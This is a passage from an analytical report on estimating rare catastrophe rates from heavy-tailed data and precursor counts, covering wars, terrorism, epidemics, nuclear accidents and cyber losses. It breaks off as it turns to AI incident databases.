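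When Grilo fitted only a power law to the same years, he got one extinction in about 8,200 years, nearly the same as Clare's estimate. So the change of variable made little difference on its own. Almost all of the gap between their estimates came from including other tail distributions and taking the median.

Clare replied that with the model this uncertain, some kind of average would be more reasonable than the median. If several distributions fit equally well and there is no reason to prefer one, the probability of an event is the average of the probabilities they give. That average can be tiny only if one is almost certain that every heavy-tailed distribution is wrong. For Grilo's 100 distributions, the average was 0.13% per year, about 20 billion times the median.

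Grilo answered that a few extreme models then largely determine the average. At one point in his ranking, adding a 34th distribution to the first 33 multiplied the average by more than 50 million. The argument for averaging is sound as a matter of probability, but each distribution has to be weighted by how plausible it is for wars. A software library can't provide those weights, and nobody chose its 111 distributions with wars in mind. Both the average and the median depend on how many heavy-tailed and thin-tailed distributions the library happens to contain.

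Grilo's more persuasive argument is that a power law makes it too likely that a very large war would go on to kill everyone. With Clauset's exponent, about 30% of wars that reached 800 million battle deaths would go on to reach eight billion. In Grilo's own models, a yearly risk as high as Clare's required at least a 15% chance of extinction once a war had killed a tenth of humanity in a single year. Grilo considered that far too high, while Clare thought it high but not ludicrous. Armies and governments might collapse long before the last survivors were in danger, but nuclear or biological weapons might keep killing people after the collapse. The chance of extinction depends on how such a war would be fought, and the record contains no similar war.

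### Deaths per war or deaths per year

Clare also objected to counting by year because most large wars last several years, so the deadliest years in the record are not independent of each other. Grilo defended the choice by arguing that people keep having children during a war. World population grew during both World Wars, and a war that killed eight billion people over a century wouldn't necessarily end humanity.

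The choice between total deaths and deaths per year matters more for some wars than for others. According to Cirillo and Taleb's figures, China's Three Kingdoms wars killed about 19% of the people then alive, so killing everyone would have taken about five times as many deaths. But the wars lasted some 60 years and killed about 0.3% of humanity per year, and killing everyone in a single year would have taken a rate more than 300 times as high.

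The variable has its largest effect when the analyst looks only at the far end of the tail. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, repeated the analysis on deaths in conflicts from 1400 to 2000, this time including civilians. The middle 90% of the distributions gave extinction probabilities from zero to about 5% per year. At 5% per year, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries, so he put more weight on power laws fitted to fewer and fewer of the deadliest years. The estimate was close to Clare's when he used almost half of the years, but fell to about 9 in a trillion per year when he used only the 32 deadliest.

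Several of the 32 years that Grilo considers a large enough sample may belong to the same war. A war that kills similar numbers of people each year adds several nearly equal values to the top of the record, which makes the tail look steeper than it would if each war counted once. The ranking of years also depends on a correction for missing deaths, which assumes that the data include 4% of deaths in 1400 and 90% in 1900. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, supplied the figures for this correction and called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The correction moves the deadliest years from the World Wars to the early 17th century, around the Thirty Years' War.

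The table compares the estimates. The first row extends Clauset's fit to eight billion battle deaths.

| What the analyst measured | Tail | One extinction-level war in |
|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths per war | Power law, Clauset's fit | 5,800 years |
| Battle deaths per war | Power law, Clare's estimate | 8,000 years |
| Share of humanity killed per year, 1816–2014 | Power law | 8,200 years |
| The same | Average of 100 distributions | 760 years |
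| The same | Median of 100 distributions | 16 trillion years |
| Share of humanity killed per year, 1400–2000 | Power law, 32 deadliest years | 110 billion years |

Clauset, who commented on a draft of Grilo's first analysis, told him that nobody should believe such estimates are accurate. This applies to the high estimates as much as the low ones. The methods agree about death tolls within the range of the record, but not about much larger ones. In Grilo's first analysis, the best-fitting distribution, the median of the best ten and the median of the best 100 all gave about a 5% yearly chance that war kills at least 0.1% of humanity. The deadliest year in that record reached 0.3%. For a year in which war kills 10%, the first two methods gave zero and the third gave about 3 in 100 million.

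## Estimates from epidemics, terrorism, industrial accidents and cyber losses

Estimates for the largest wars cannot be checked within the lifetime of anyone alive today. Terrorist attacks, epidemics, nuclear accidents and cyber losses happen more often, and some researchers who extrapolated from them made forecasts that can be checked within a decade or two.

### A forecast about terrorism

After estimating the past probability of an attack on the scale of 11 September, Clauset and Woodard forecast the probability that at least one attack anywhere in the world between 2012 and 2021 would kill 2,749 people or more. They assumed that the distribution of attack sizes would stay as it had been since 1968, and they considered three possible numbers of deadly attacks per year.

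| Deadly attacks per year | Lognormal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 (the level of 2007) | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

No attack on that scale took place. The deadliest attack since 2001 was the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, which came after the forecast period and killed 1,200 people, according to Vision of Humanity's *Deadliest terror groups in 2024*.

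Whether this counts against the forecast depends on how many deadly attacks there were. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), from a research group at the University of Maryland, counts nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014, falling over five years to about 8,500 in 2019. Many of these killed nobody. If half were deadly, there were about 4,000 to 8,500 deadly attacks a year, between the middle and highest scenarios. At 5,000 a year, the power law gives about a 79% chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September over the decade, and the lognormal gives about 41%. The absence of such an attack therefore favours the lognormal, but by less than three to one.

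Attacks with at least 1,000 deaths are a better test because the models predict more of them. At 5,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law predicts six or seven over the decade. Vision of Humanity counts four since 1970, but those of 2001 and 2023 fall outside the forecast period, so at most two happened within it. Under the power law, the chance of two or fewer is about 4%, which suggests its tail was too heavy for that decade. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, however, it would predict only two or three, and two would not be surprising.

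The attacks were also not independent. Iraq had more of them than any other country every year from 2013 to 2017, largely because of the Islamic State. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that discussants of the forecast had questioned its assumption that attacks are independent and come from a single distribution. If a few campaigns produce most of the attacks, a decade of data contains less information than the same number of independent attacks would.

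### Epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments ended many of them. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. The tail of the intensity distribution followed a power law with an α of 1.71.

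The distribution of epidemic intensities looked the same throughout the period, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the distribution fixed and let the rate change. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year. An epidemic that intense had a return period of 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, and has one of 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the 400 years would fall to 127.

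Their 95% interval for the 400-year figure, 332 to 489 years, is too narrow. They obtained it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50%, which allows for errors in the historical death tolls but not for the small number of epidemics. The standard formula for sampling error, applied to the 151 epidemics above their threshold, gives a range of roughly 150 to 1,100 years.

COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year when they wrote, and they estimated a return period of 59 years for epidemics of that intensity. But lockdowns and other measures had kept deaths down. If eight times as many people would have died without those measures, the return period is 209 years. The longer figure is the better comparison with the historical record, which consists of epidemics from before modern medicine. The 59-year figure is the average time between epidemics that would be as deadly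 as COVID-19 was, even with little done to stop them.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their method for wars to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. They fitted the tail to the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 people. Their α was 1.62, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.7. They didn't calculate return periods. Any estimate of these would depend heavily on how many early epidemics left no record, since only 12 of the 72 began before 1500. Their data include COVID-19 at its April 2020 toll of 133,500 deaths, which is below the threshold for the tail. About a year later, Marani and colleagues put the toll at 3.5 million.

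Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal fits the same 72 epidemics well. The power law's exponent kept rising as he raised the minimum epidemic size, as it would if the true distribution were lognormal. The power law fit about as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

For this record, the threshold affects the estimate more than the type of distribution does. Corral's power law, fitted above 33,000 deaths, gives an epidemic that has killed 1,000 people about a 1.7% chance of killing a billion. Cirillo and Taleb's fit, with its higher threshold, gives about 0.4%, and Corral's lognormal gives about 0.25%. The lognormal is so wide that it closely resembles a power law even at a billion deaths, which is only about ten times the Black Death's toll.

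### Extrapolating to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolated much further, in what they called a "naive" calculation. They took an α of 1.5 from earlier work on chemical and biological terrorism, which makes an attack that kills at least 5 billion people about 70,000 times rarer than one that kills at least one person. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack that large would lead to extinction, and got an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

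They did the same for wars, using an α of 1.41 and a rate of one new war every two years. They attributed a tenth of the largest wars to biological weapons, which gave an annual extinction risk of 5 in 10 million.

The terrorism estimate starts from a figure of one attack a year, which includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody, but the formula treats every attack as having killed at least one person. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the estimate's main source caused any deaths, so counting only deadly attacks would reduce the estimate by a factor of about 40. An error of 0.1 in α would change the estimate by a factor of about nine.

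Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer the figures only as rough orders of magnitude and note that the historical record can't reflect biotechnology that makes such weapons easier to build. Participants in an informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Over the same 92 years, the annual risk from the terrorism calculation adds up to about 0.013%.

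The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt stayed closer to the historical record in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. The frequency of such events was roughly inversely proportional to their size, equivalent to an α of 2, so he estimated a rate of 0.2% per year for events that kill at least 10%.

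Smaller events in Steinhardt's data are rarer than that pattern predicts. Those that killed at least 0.1% of humanity occurred at a rate of 0.08 per year, compared with a predicted 0.2. Historians may have missed some, or the pattern may not hold at that size. He suspects reporting bias because the recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, for famines as well as for wars. His rate also combines causes whose frequencies have changed in different ways. Nine famines killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the 20th century, and one did in the second half.

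### Nuclear accidents and dragon kings

Extrapolation can also fail because the largest events are larger than a tail fitted to the other events would predict. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) looked for such events among 174 accidents at nuclear power facilities from 1946 to 2014. They estimated the cost of each accident in 2013 dollars, counting every death as a loss of $6 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost.

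The distribution of nuclear accident costs changed after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety reforms prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones, and that operators may also have started to report more small accidents. They fitted a power law to the accidents after 1980 and got an α of 1.55.

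A dragon king is an extreme event that does not belong to the same distribution as smaller events, usually because a mechanism amplifies an event once it passes a certain point. In a reactor, one failure can cause others until the operators lose control. If such a mechanism exists, a tail fitted to smaller accidents underestimates the probability of the largest ones.

The evidence for dragon kings is stronger for radiation than for cost. Four accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, released far more radiation than a power law fitted to the others would predict, and these releases were similar in size. A model with a separate group for the largest releases fitted significantly better (p = 0.04). But the test used only 15 accidents, and the cluster was visible in the data before Wheatley and colleagues chose the model. The p-values for the three costliest accidents were around 0.1. *Multiple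 Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but notes that the shape of the data weakens its tests.

Wheatley and colleagues also forecast a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one like Chernobyl within 27, and one like Fukushima within 50. The 10-year period ended in 2025 without such an accident. Since the model gave that outcome a 50% chance, it is almost no evidence for or against the model.

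### Cyber losses

Cyber losses are the closest of these cases to AI incidents. A flaw in one widely used product can affect thousands of organisations at once, the technology changes quickly, and there is little data on large events. The longest list of cyber catastrophes has 24 events from about 30 years, each with losses of at least $800 million. Only six are from the past decade, which is too few to fit the tail of a loss distribution.

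Max Henderson and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. "Cyber kittens" are events that cost less than $1 billion but, like cyber catastrophes, affect several organisations through a common cause. They used a language model to find such events in descriptions of insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found over 150 events with at least two victims each, based on more than 5,000 claims. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors.

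The claims did not show the full economic losses, because insurance policies have deductibles and limits. Henderson and colleagues instead measured each event's size by the number of insured victims, weighted to adjust for yearly differences in the number of claims. This measure matched cost only loosely. The four events known to have cost at least $1 billion all ranked in the top ten, but one was only seventh, and the researchers accept that two events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost.

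A power law with an α of 1.74 passed the simulation test with a p-value of 0.524. An event ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 times rarer. (The paper prints 10^−1.74 instead of 10^−0.74 in this calculation, but its result is right.) A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff fitted slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper uses the pure power law for extrapolation partly to get a worst case.

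The largest event in the data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The table gives the average return period and its standard deviation over 10,000 resampled records.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 | 474 years | 1,904 years |
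| 1,000 | 906 years | 4,486 years |

Henderson and colleagues equate an event 100 times the size of MOVEit with a loss of about $200 billion, and conclude that insurers could absorb one every 206 years. But 206 years is an average with a standard deviation three times as large, so a minority of very long return periods pulls it up. Using an α of 1.74 to extrapolate from the 4.2-year return period of a MOVEit-sized event gives 127 years.

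Averaging return periods also understates the annual risk. If half of the fits gave a return period of 20 years and half gave 400, the average return period would be 210 years, which suggests an annual chance of about 0.5%. But the average of the annual chances, which is the figure an insurer needs, is 2.6%, or one event in 38 years. The last row of the table also looks wrong. With an α of 1.74, an event four times as large should have a return period 2.8 times as long, but the return period in the table less than doubles between 250 and 1,000 times the size of MOVEit.

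Over 28 years, the fitted tail predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the longer list of catastrophes has nine such events between 1998 and 2026. With an expected number of one, the chance of nine or more is about one in a million. Uncertainty in the fit makes the mismatch less extreme, but even with an expected number of three, the chance would be only 0.4%.

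Henderson and colleagues note that 82% of the losses on the list occurred from 1998 to 2004, and that only three of the nine events are more recent. (The paper says "from 2025 to present", apparently a misprint for 2005.) They add that victim counts don't correspond exactly to losses. When they compare events with the $1.7 billion loss from the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 instead, only one event since 2005 was ten times as large. They therefore consider the prediction plausible.

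This explanation makes the tail consistent with the past two decades, but it undermines the extrapolation. If large events were much more common before 2005, the process was not stationary, and five years of claims can't show whether it will stay the same for another two centuries. Changing the unit from MOVEit to CrowdStrike after finding a mismatch also makes the test easier to pass.

The estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. With the same α, a $200 billion loss would occur about once every 29 years based on the nine events of at least $10 billion in 28 years, about every 64 years based on the three since 2005, and about every 130 years based on the single event ten times as large as CrowdStrike. All three intervals are shorter than 206 years.

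The true tail could still be thinner than a power law. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard about it shut down their computers before the malware reached them. Henderson and colleagues suggest that such reactions limit the largest losses. The number of victims also can't exceed the number of organisations that hold policies, so it stops growing at that limit even if the damage continues.

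### What the better records have

The terrorism and epidemic records measure severity in deaths, which have no highest category. Wheatley and colleagues measured nuclear accidents in dollars rather than on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which rates them from 1 to 7. Each level is supposed to be about ten times as severe as the one below, but costs rose by a factor of only about 2.7 per level, and levels 3 and 4 were statistically indistinguishable. Fukushima would have needed a rating between 10 and 11 to match its cost. An analyst with only the ratings could not have seen how much worse it was than other accidents at level 7.

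Good records also include nearly all events above the fitting threshold. Journalists are unlikely to miss a nuclear accident that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or, in most countries, a terrorist attack that kills ten people. When Wheatley and colleagues included accidents that cost less than $20 million, their estimate of α fell, as it typically does when small events go unreported. The cyber study is less likely to miss events because victims have a financial reason to file a claim, but it covers only insured organisations.

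When the distribution of event sizes is stable, an analyst can deal with a changing event rate separately, as Marani and colleagues did for epidemics and Clauset and Woodard did for terrorism. The size distribution of nuclear accidents changed around 1979, so Wheatley and colleagues had to discard the earlier accidents and fit the tail to 59 later ones. The cyber claims cover too short a period to show whether their size distribution is stable.

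## Counting near-accidents in nuclear power

Severe nuclear accidents are rare, but operators have reported many thousands of smaller failures. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used these reports to study how close American reactors come to severe core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program pioneered this approach, known as the precursor method.

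*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the NRC's precursor programme to a committee that reviewed the first large study of reactor risk. In 1978 the committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors as they occurred. The programme began the following summer, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### From event reports to precursors

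US law requires nuclear plants to report every failure of a safety function and every departure from the conditions of their licence. The NRC keeps inspectors at each plant and can impose severe penalties, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". For the programme's first study, published in 1982, J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka's team screened summaries of about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They kept 529 for closer study, including reports that two or more things had failed at once or that a plant had lost its outside power supply. They checked these against the plants' design documents and identified 169 precursors.

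Some precursors are initiating events that safety systems must respond to, such as the loss of a reactor's normal water supply. The analyst estimates the chance that enough of those systems would have failed for the core to be damaged.

Others are failures of a safety system while nothing else was wrong. In 1974, for example, all three backup feedwater pumps at Turkey Point 3 in Florida failed to start during a test, partly because workers had overtightened the packing that seals them. For such a failure, the analyst also needs the chance that an initiating event would have happened while the system was out of action. Minarick and Kukielka assumed that a system that failed a routine test had been broken for half the time between tests, or about 15 days if the tests are monthly. Plants lost outside power about 0.04 times a year, so the chance of losing it in those 15 days is about 0.0016.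 The analyst multiplies this by the chance that the remaining systems would have failed too.

The study also gave less weight to failures that operators could have fixed. A failure counted as a tenth of a failure if they could have fixed it quickly from the control room, and as half if they could have fixed it at the equipment.

### An event tree for the Browns Ferry fire

An event tree begins with an initiating event and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in core damage to get the conditional accident probability.

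On 22 March 1975, an electrical cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama disabled much of the equipment for cooling one of the plant's reactors. Reactors keep producing heat after shutdown, so they need a continuous supply of water. High-pressure pumps can inject it directly. If those fail, operators can open relief valves to lower the pressure enough for low-pressure pumps to take over.

The table compares the study's probabilities for the fire with those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that reviewed the study. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), who worked for the company that had carried out much of the study, give both sets of probabilities in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"*.

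| Failure | Study | Industry institute |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Core damage | 0.39 | below 0.0036 |

The study treats high-pressure cooling as certain to fail. Operators then have a 0.25 chance of being unable to lower the pressure, which leads to core damage. In the other 0.75 of cases, low-pressure cooling has a 0.1 chance of failing, which adds 0.075 and brings the total to 0.325. A 1 in 10 chance that cooling would have failed later would account for the rest of the study's 0.39. The institute's figures give 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035, which is less than a hundredth of the study's result.

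Most of the gap comes from high-pressure cooling. A small pump that normally serves the control rods kept running throughout the fire and supplied about 100 gallons of water a minute. Basin and colleagues note that operators could have raised this to about 225 gallons by opening one valve, and that about 218 would have kept the fuel covered. The operators used other pumps instead, and the water never fell below 1.2 metres above the fuel. An analyst has to estimate how likely they would have been to think of the valve if those other pumps had failed, and can't determine this from the reports of the fire.

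### The estimate for 1969–1979

The study covered 432 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). It calculated the accident rate by dividing the sum of the conditional accident probabilities by this number. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because its core was damaged, and the Browns Ferry fire counted as 0.39. A 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California counted as 0.25. A dropped light bulb had cut power to some of the plant's instruments, and the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, boiled dry.

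The probabilities for these three events add up to 1.64, or 0.0038 per reactor-year. After adding the other precursors and making a rough allowance for double-counting, Minarick and Kukielka estimated a rate of 0.0017 to 0.0045 core-damage accidents per reactor-year, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The detailed risk studies of individual plants averaged about 0.0003 per reactor-year, according to an NRC memo on the programme (Minogue 1983, *Interim Research Information Letter 136*).

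Those involved knew that the estimate was uncertain. Purple (1982) sent the study's summary and preface to reactor licensing boards in *Board Notification*. In the preface, William Cottrell, who directed the centre that produced the study, wrote that the rate could be two to three times too low or ten to a hundred times too high. He also asked whether, under the conditions of early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected once every four years or once every hundred, which can't be determined from a single accident.

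### The industry's reply

The institute concluded that the study's rate was about thirty times too high. It objected that the event trees left out equipment that real plants had, that some of the selected failures were irrelevant, and that the study underestimated operators' ability to improvise. It also accounted for improvements plants had made since Three Mile Island and other accidents.

Some of the complaints about plant details were right. The owner of the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin pointed out that the study was wrong about the reactor's cooling systems. Correcting the mistake reduced the conditional accident probability of one event from 0.018 to 0.00012.

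The study estimated the risk in the years up to 1979, whereas the institute's lower figure allows for later improvements. That would be reasonable in a forecast, but here it means the figure partly describes safer reactors than the ones the study assessed. Purple expected the changes that the NRC had already ordered to remove about 85% of the risk that the study had found.

Minogue also disputed the factor of thirty, which the institute had apparently reached by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the totals for the remaining precursors. When the NRC used the same method to calculate accident rates from each side's probabilities, the rates differed by a factor of about four to seven.

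| | Study | Industry institute |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Accidents per reactor-year, all precursors | 0.0045 | 0.00076 |

The institute got its 0.27 for Three Mile Island by counting the accident as one in about 1,500 reactor-years of operation in the US and other countries, instead of one in 432 in the US alone. But it did not search the additional years for precursors, so it enlarged the denominator without checking whether the numerator should grow too. The two sides' largest disagreement about the overall rate was how to count Three Mile Island. If it counts as one accident in 432 reactor-years, the institute's own figures for everything else give a total of about 0.0024, well inside the study's range.

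The study's and the institute's estimates for individual events still differed widely. The institute gave a lower probability for all but one of the events it reassessed. Basin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to a consistent difference in judgement between the two groups. Ranking the events was less controversial than estimating their absolute probabilities, and Minogue considered ranking the most reliable use of the method.

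### The later record

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count 3,440 US reactor-years since 1980 in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), and no American power reactor suffered core damage in that time. At the study's rate, we would expect 6 to 15 core-damage accidents over those reactor-years. If the rate were thirty times lower, as the institute argued, we would expect 0.2 to 0.5.

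This record shows that the risk after 1979 was well below the study's estimate for earlier years, but not that the estimate was wrong for those years. At a rate thirty times lower, the chance of even one accident in the 432 reactor-years up to 1979 would have been only 2% to 6%. But that comparison is also biased, because the programme began just after the accident and the study's period ended in the same year.

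The programme's own estimate fell quickly. Sattison gives rates of 0.0023 for 1969–1979 and 0.00016 for 1980–1981. Using precursors since 1980, Wheatley and colleagues estimate about 0.00006 per reactor-year, which predicts 0.2 accidents in 3,440 reactor-years. The absence of any accident fits that estimate but is weak evidence for it, because even a rate ten times as high would leave a 13% chance of seeing none.

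Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of 0.00033 per reactor-year, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.001. The interval assumes that the accidents were independent, but one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima.

The tsunami also exposed a weakness of precursor counting. Without the events connected with Fukushima, precursors in Japan, South Korea and India give a rate of about 0.00014 damaged cores per reactor-year. At that rate, 0.4 cores would have been damaged in the region's 2,800 reactor-years, but three were. The conditional probabilities are rough, since Wheatley and colleagues converted them from international severity ratings. But adding up precursors such as pump failures and power cuts leaves out the risk from a very large tsunami unless a smaller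 one has already caused a precursor.

### Counting the same accident more than once

Adding up conditional probabilities tends to overestimate the accident rate even if every probability is correct. Suppose reactors lose their normal water supply 1,000 times. The backup pumps fail 1 time in 100, and when they do, emergency cooling fails 1 time in 10. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

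*An interpretation of accident precursor data*, an NRC paper, describes how analysts score accident precursors. They assign each failure that happened the probability that operators could not have fixed it, and each failure that might have followed its usual probability. In a typical set of 1,000 events, the backup pumps work 990 times. Each of those events scores 0.001, because the pumps and emergency cooling could both have failed, and together they contribute 0.99. In nine events the pumps fail but emergency cooling works, and these score 0.1 each, adding 0.9. The remaining event is an accident and scores 1. The total is 2.89, almost three times the one accident that occurred.

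The analyst could instead have multiplied the 1,000 losses of water by 0.001, multiplied the 10 pump failures by 0.1, or counted the one accident. Each method gives the right answer of one. The sum is too high because it nearly adds all three together. With more backup systems, the error can be larger. Minarick and Kukielka accepted that their calculation might be up to three times too high for this reason, while some NRC staff thought the error could be considerably greater.

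The study estimated the failure probability of backup feedwater pumps from eight events, including Three Mile Island and Rancho Seco. These events added their own scores to the total and also raised the scores of other events in which the same pumps might have failed.

Minogue describes a proposed correction that splits each event into the failures that happened and the further failures an accident would have required. To avoid bias, the analyst has to decide where to split the events before looking at the data. Otherwise the analyst may be tempted to start each calculation from the most alarming point the event reached.

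Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens, Vicki Bier, and Lee Abramson later proposed three other estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* (1998) compares them with the simple sum, using precursors from 1990 to 1993, to find out how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice. Because the true accident rate is unknown, the comparison can show how much the estimators differ but not which is most accurate. The argument that the sum is biased therefore has to rest on theory, as in the example above.

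Sattison's counts for those four years help show how large the bias could be. He sorts the precursors into tenfold bands of conditional accident probability. Assigning each precursor the middle value of its band on a logarithmic scale gives a sum of about 0.014 accidents. For a fleet of just over 100 reactors, that is about 3 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, or 1 per 100,000 if the sum is three times too high. Using the highest or lowest value in each band would make the rate about three times higher or lower, so the rounding matters as much as the double-counting.

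Omissions, however, lower the estimate. The reports for those years contain about 100 precursors, but they also list 168 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. The sum counts those 168 events as zero.

### Checking the risk models

Precursors are more reliable for checking parts of a plant's risk model than for estimating its overall accident rate. Minogue explains that estimates become less reliable further along an event tree because they depend more on calculation and less on observation. Data are plentiful at the start of the tree. The 1982 study found that plants lost outside power for at least half an hour about 0.041 times a year, close to the 0.04 used in the Reactor Safety Study, the large risk assessment of 1975.

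The two studies disagreed much more about backup feedwater pumps. The Reactor Safety Study's median estimate was 0.000037 failures per demand, while the estimate from the precursors was 0.0011, about thirty times as high. Even the industry institute's figure of 0.000215 was nearly six times the Reactor Safety Study's. Basin and colleagues add that more than half of the failures behind the precursor figure happened at plants whose feedwater systems an NRC review had ranked as fairly reliable. Eight events are too few to establish a precise failure rate, but they gave engineers good reason to re-examine the pumps.

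Precursors can also reveal accident paths that are missing from a model. Basin and colleagues found that an unpublished risk assessment of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey left out a sequence that had already occurred there in 1979. The problem persisted as models became more detailed. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of the US precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010.

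An NRC policy paper from the mid-2000s lists a "partial check" on risk models among the programme's objectives. It also sets a target of no more than one event a year with a conditional accident probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The 1982 study had found 52 such events in 11 years. Sattison counts only three from 1987 to 1997, but he warns against reading the reports as a trend because the NRC repeatedly changed its models and its rules for selecting events.

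### Fixed ratios of minor to major accidents

A much simpler way to use small accidents is to assume that they occur in a fixed ratio to large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. This is known as Heinrich's triangle, with the one major injury at the top. If the ratio were constant, a safety manager could predict serious accidents by counting minor ones and prevent them by reducing minor ones.

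The ratio gives every small accident the same weight, regardless of what it could have led to. A cut finger in a reactor building and the failure of all three backup pumps would both count as accidents without major injury. The precursor method gives the cut finger almost no weight, because it could not plausibly lead to core damage.

Nuclear power also provides evidence against a fixed ratio. Precursors were about as common per reactor-year in 1980–1981 as in the previous decade, yet the estimated rate of core damage fell by a factor of about 14. Much of that fall occurred because there was no second accident like Three Mile Island, but Sattison also reports that the typical precursor had become less dangerous. The cost records discussed earlier may be similar evidence, since moderate accidents became cheaper after 1979 while the tail of the cost distribution became heavier.

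The recorded ratio of minor to serious events also varies between regions. Wheatley and colleagues' database has 245 American precursors in the two lowest international severity categories and 15 at level 3 or above, a ratio of 16 to 1. The Eastern European figures are 12 and 15. Minor events were probably not rarer than serious ones there. More likely, fewer of them were recorded, and anyone who used the ratio to predict serious accidents would have been badly misled.

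In other industries, minor and severe accidents often have different causes. At an oil refinery, falls and vehicle collisions account for many injuries, while explosions usually involve failures of equipment, instruments or procedures for handling dangerous materials. Before the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had treated declining injury rates as a sign that the plant was becoming safer. The disaster began when a tower overflowed with flammable liquid, which better protection against falls would not have prevented. A ratio of minor to severe accidents is more useful within a single type of accident, such as falls from the same kind of ladder, as long as working conditions stay the same.

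### What made the nuclear method possible

The programme could rely on reports that plants had to file by law, but these had gaps. For example, plants did not have to report losses of their normal feedwater, so Minarick and Kukielka took the frequency from a separate review that had counted about 80 such losses over three years. They could fill this gap because they knew from the reporting rules what was missing.

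Exposure was also easy to measure, since the NRC knows when each reactor started and how long it has run. Routine tests supplied another denominator. If operators test a pump every month, an analyst can divide the number of times it failed to start by the number of times it was supposed to start.

The reactors also had known designs, and there were few enough types to model. The first study used one set of event trees for each of the two types of commercial reactor in the US. By 1994 analysts had 75 plant-specific models for just over 100 reactors. Sattison writes that a very specific model leaves too little operating data to evaluate events with confidence, while a very general one hides differences between plants. One NRC review found that the estimated reliability of backup feedwater systems varied by up to a factor of 100 between plants.

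Engineers also had measured failure rates for the equipment on each branch of the tree. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) used US data on components such as pumps and generators to build simplified models that can score precursors at many plants. The models' estimates of core-damage rates agreed well with those from much larger plant-specific models.

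Human behaviour is harder to measure. About 38% of the significant precursors in the 1982 study involved human error, and assumptions about what operators would do caused much of the dispute over Browns Ferry. Four decades later, Ayoub and colleagues still relied on general estimates and expert opinion for many human errors. Where they had no better information, they allowed the probability to vary by a factor of ten.

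## What AI incident databases record

Unlike the nuclear programme, the organisations that record AI incidents have no common rules for what to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

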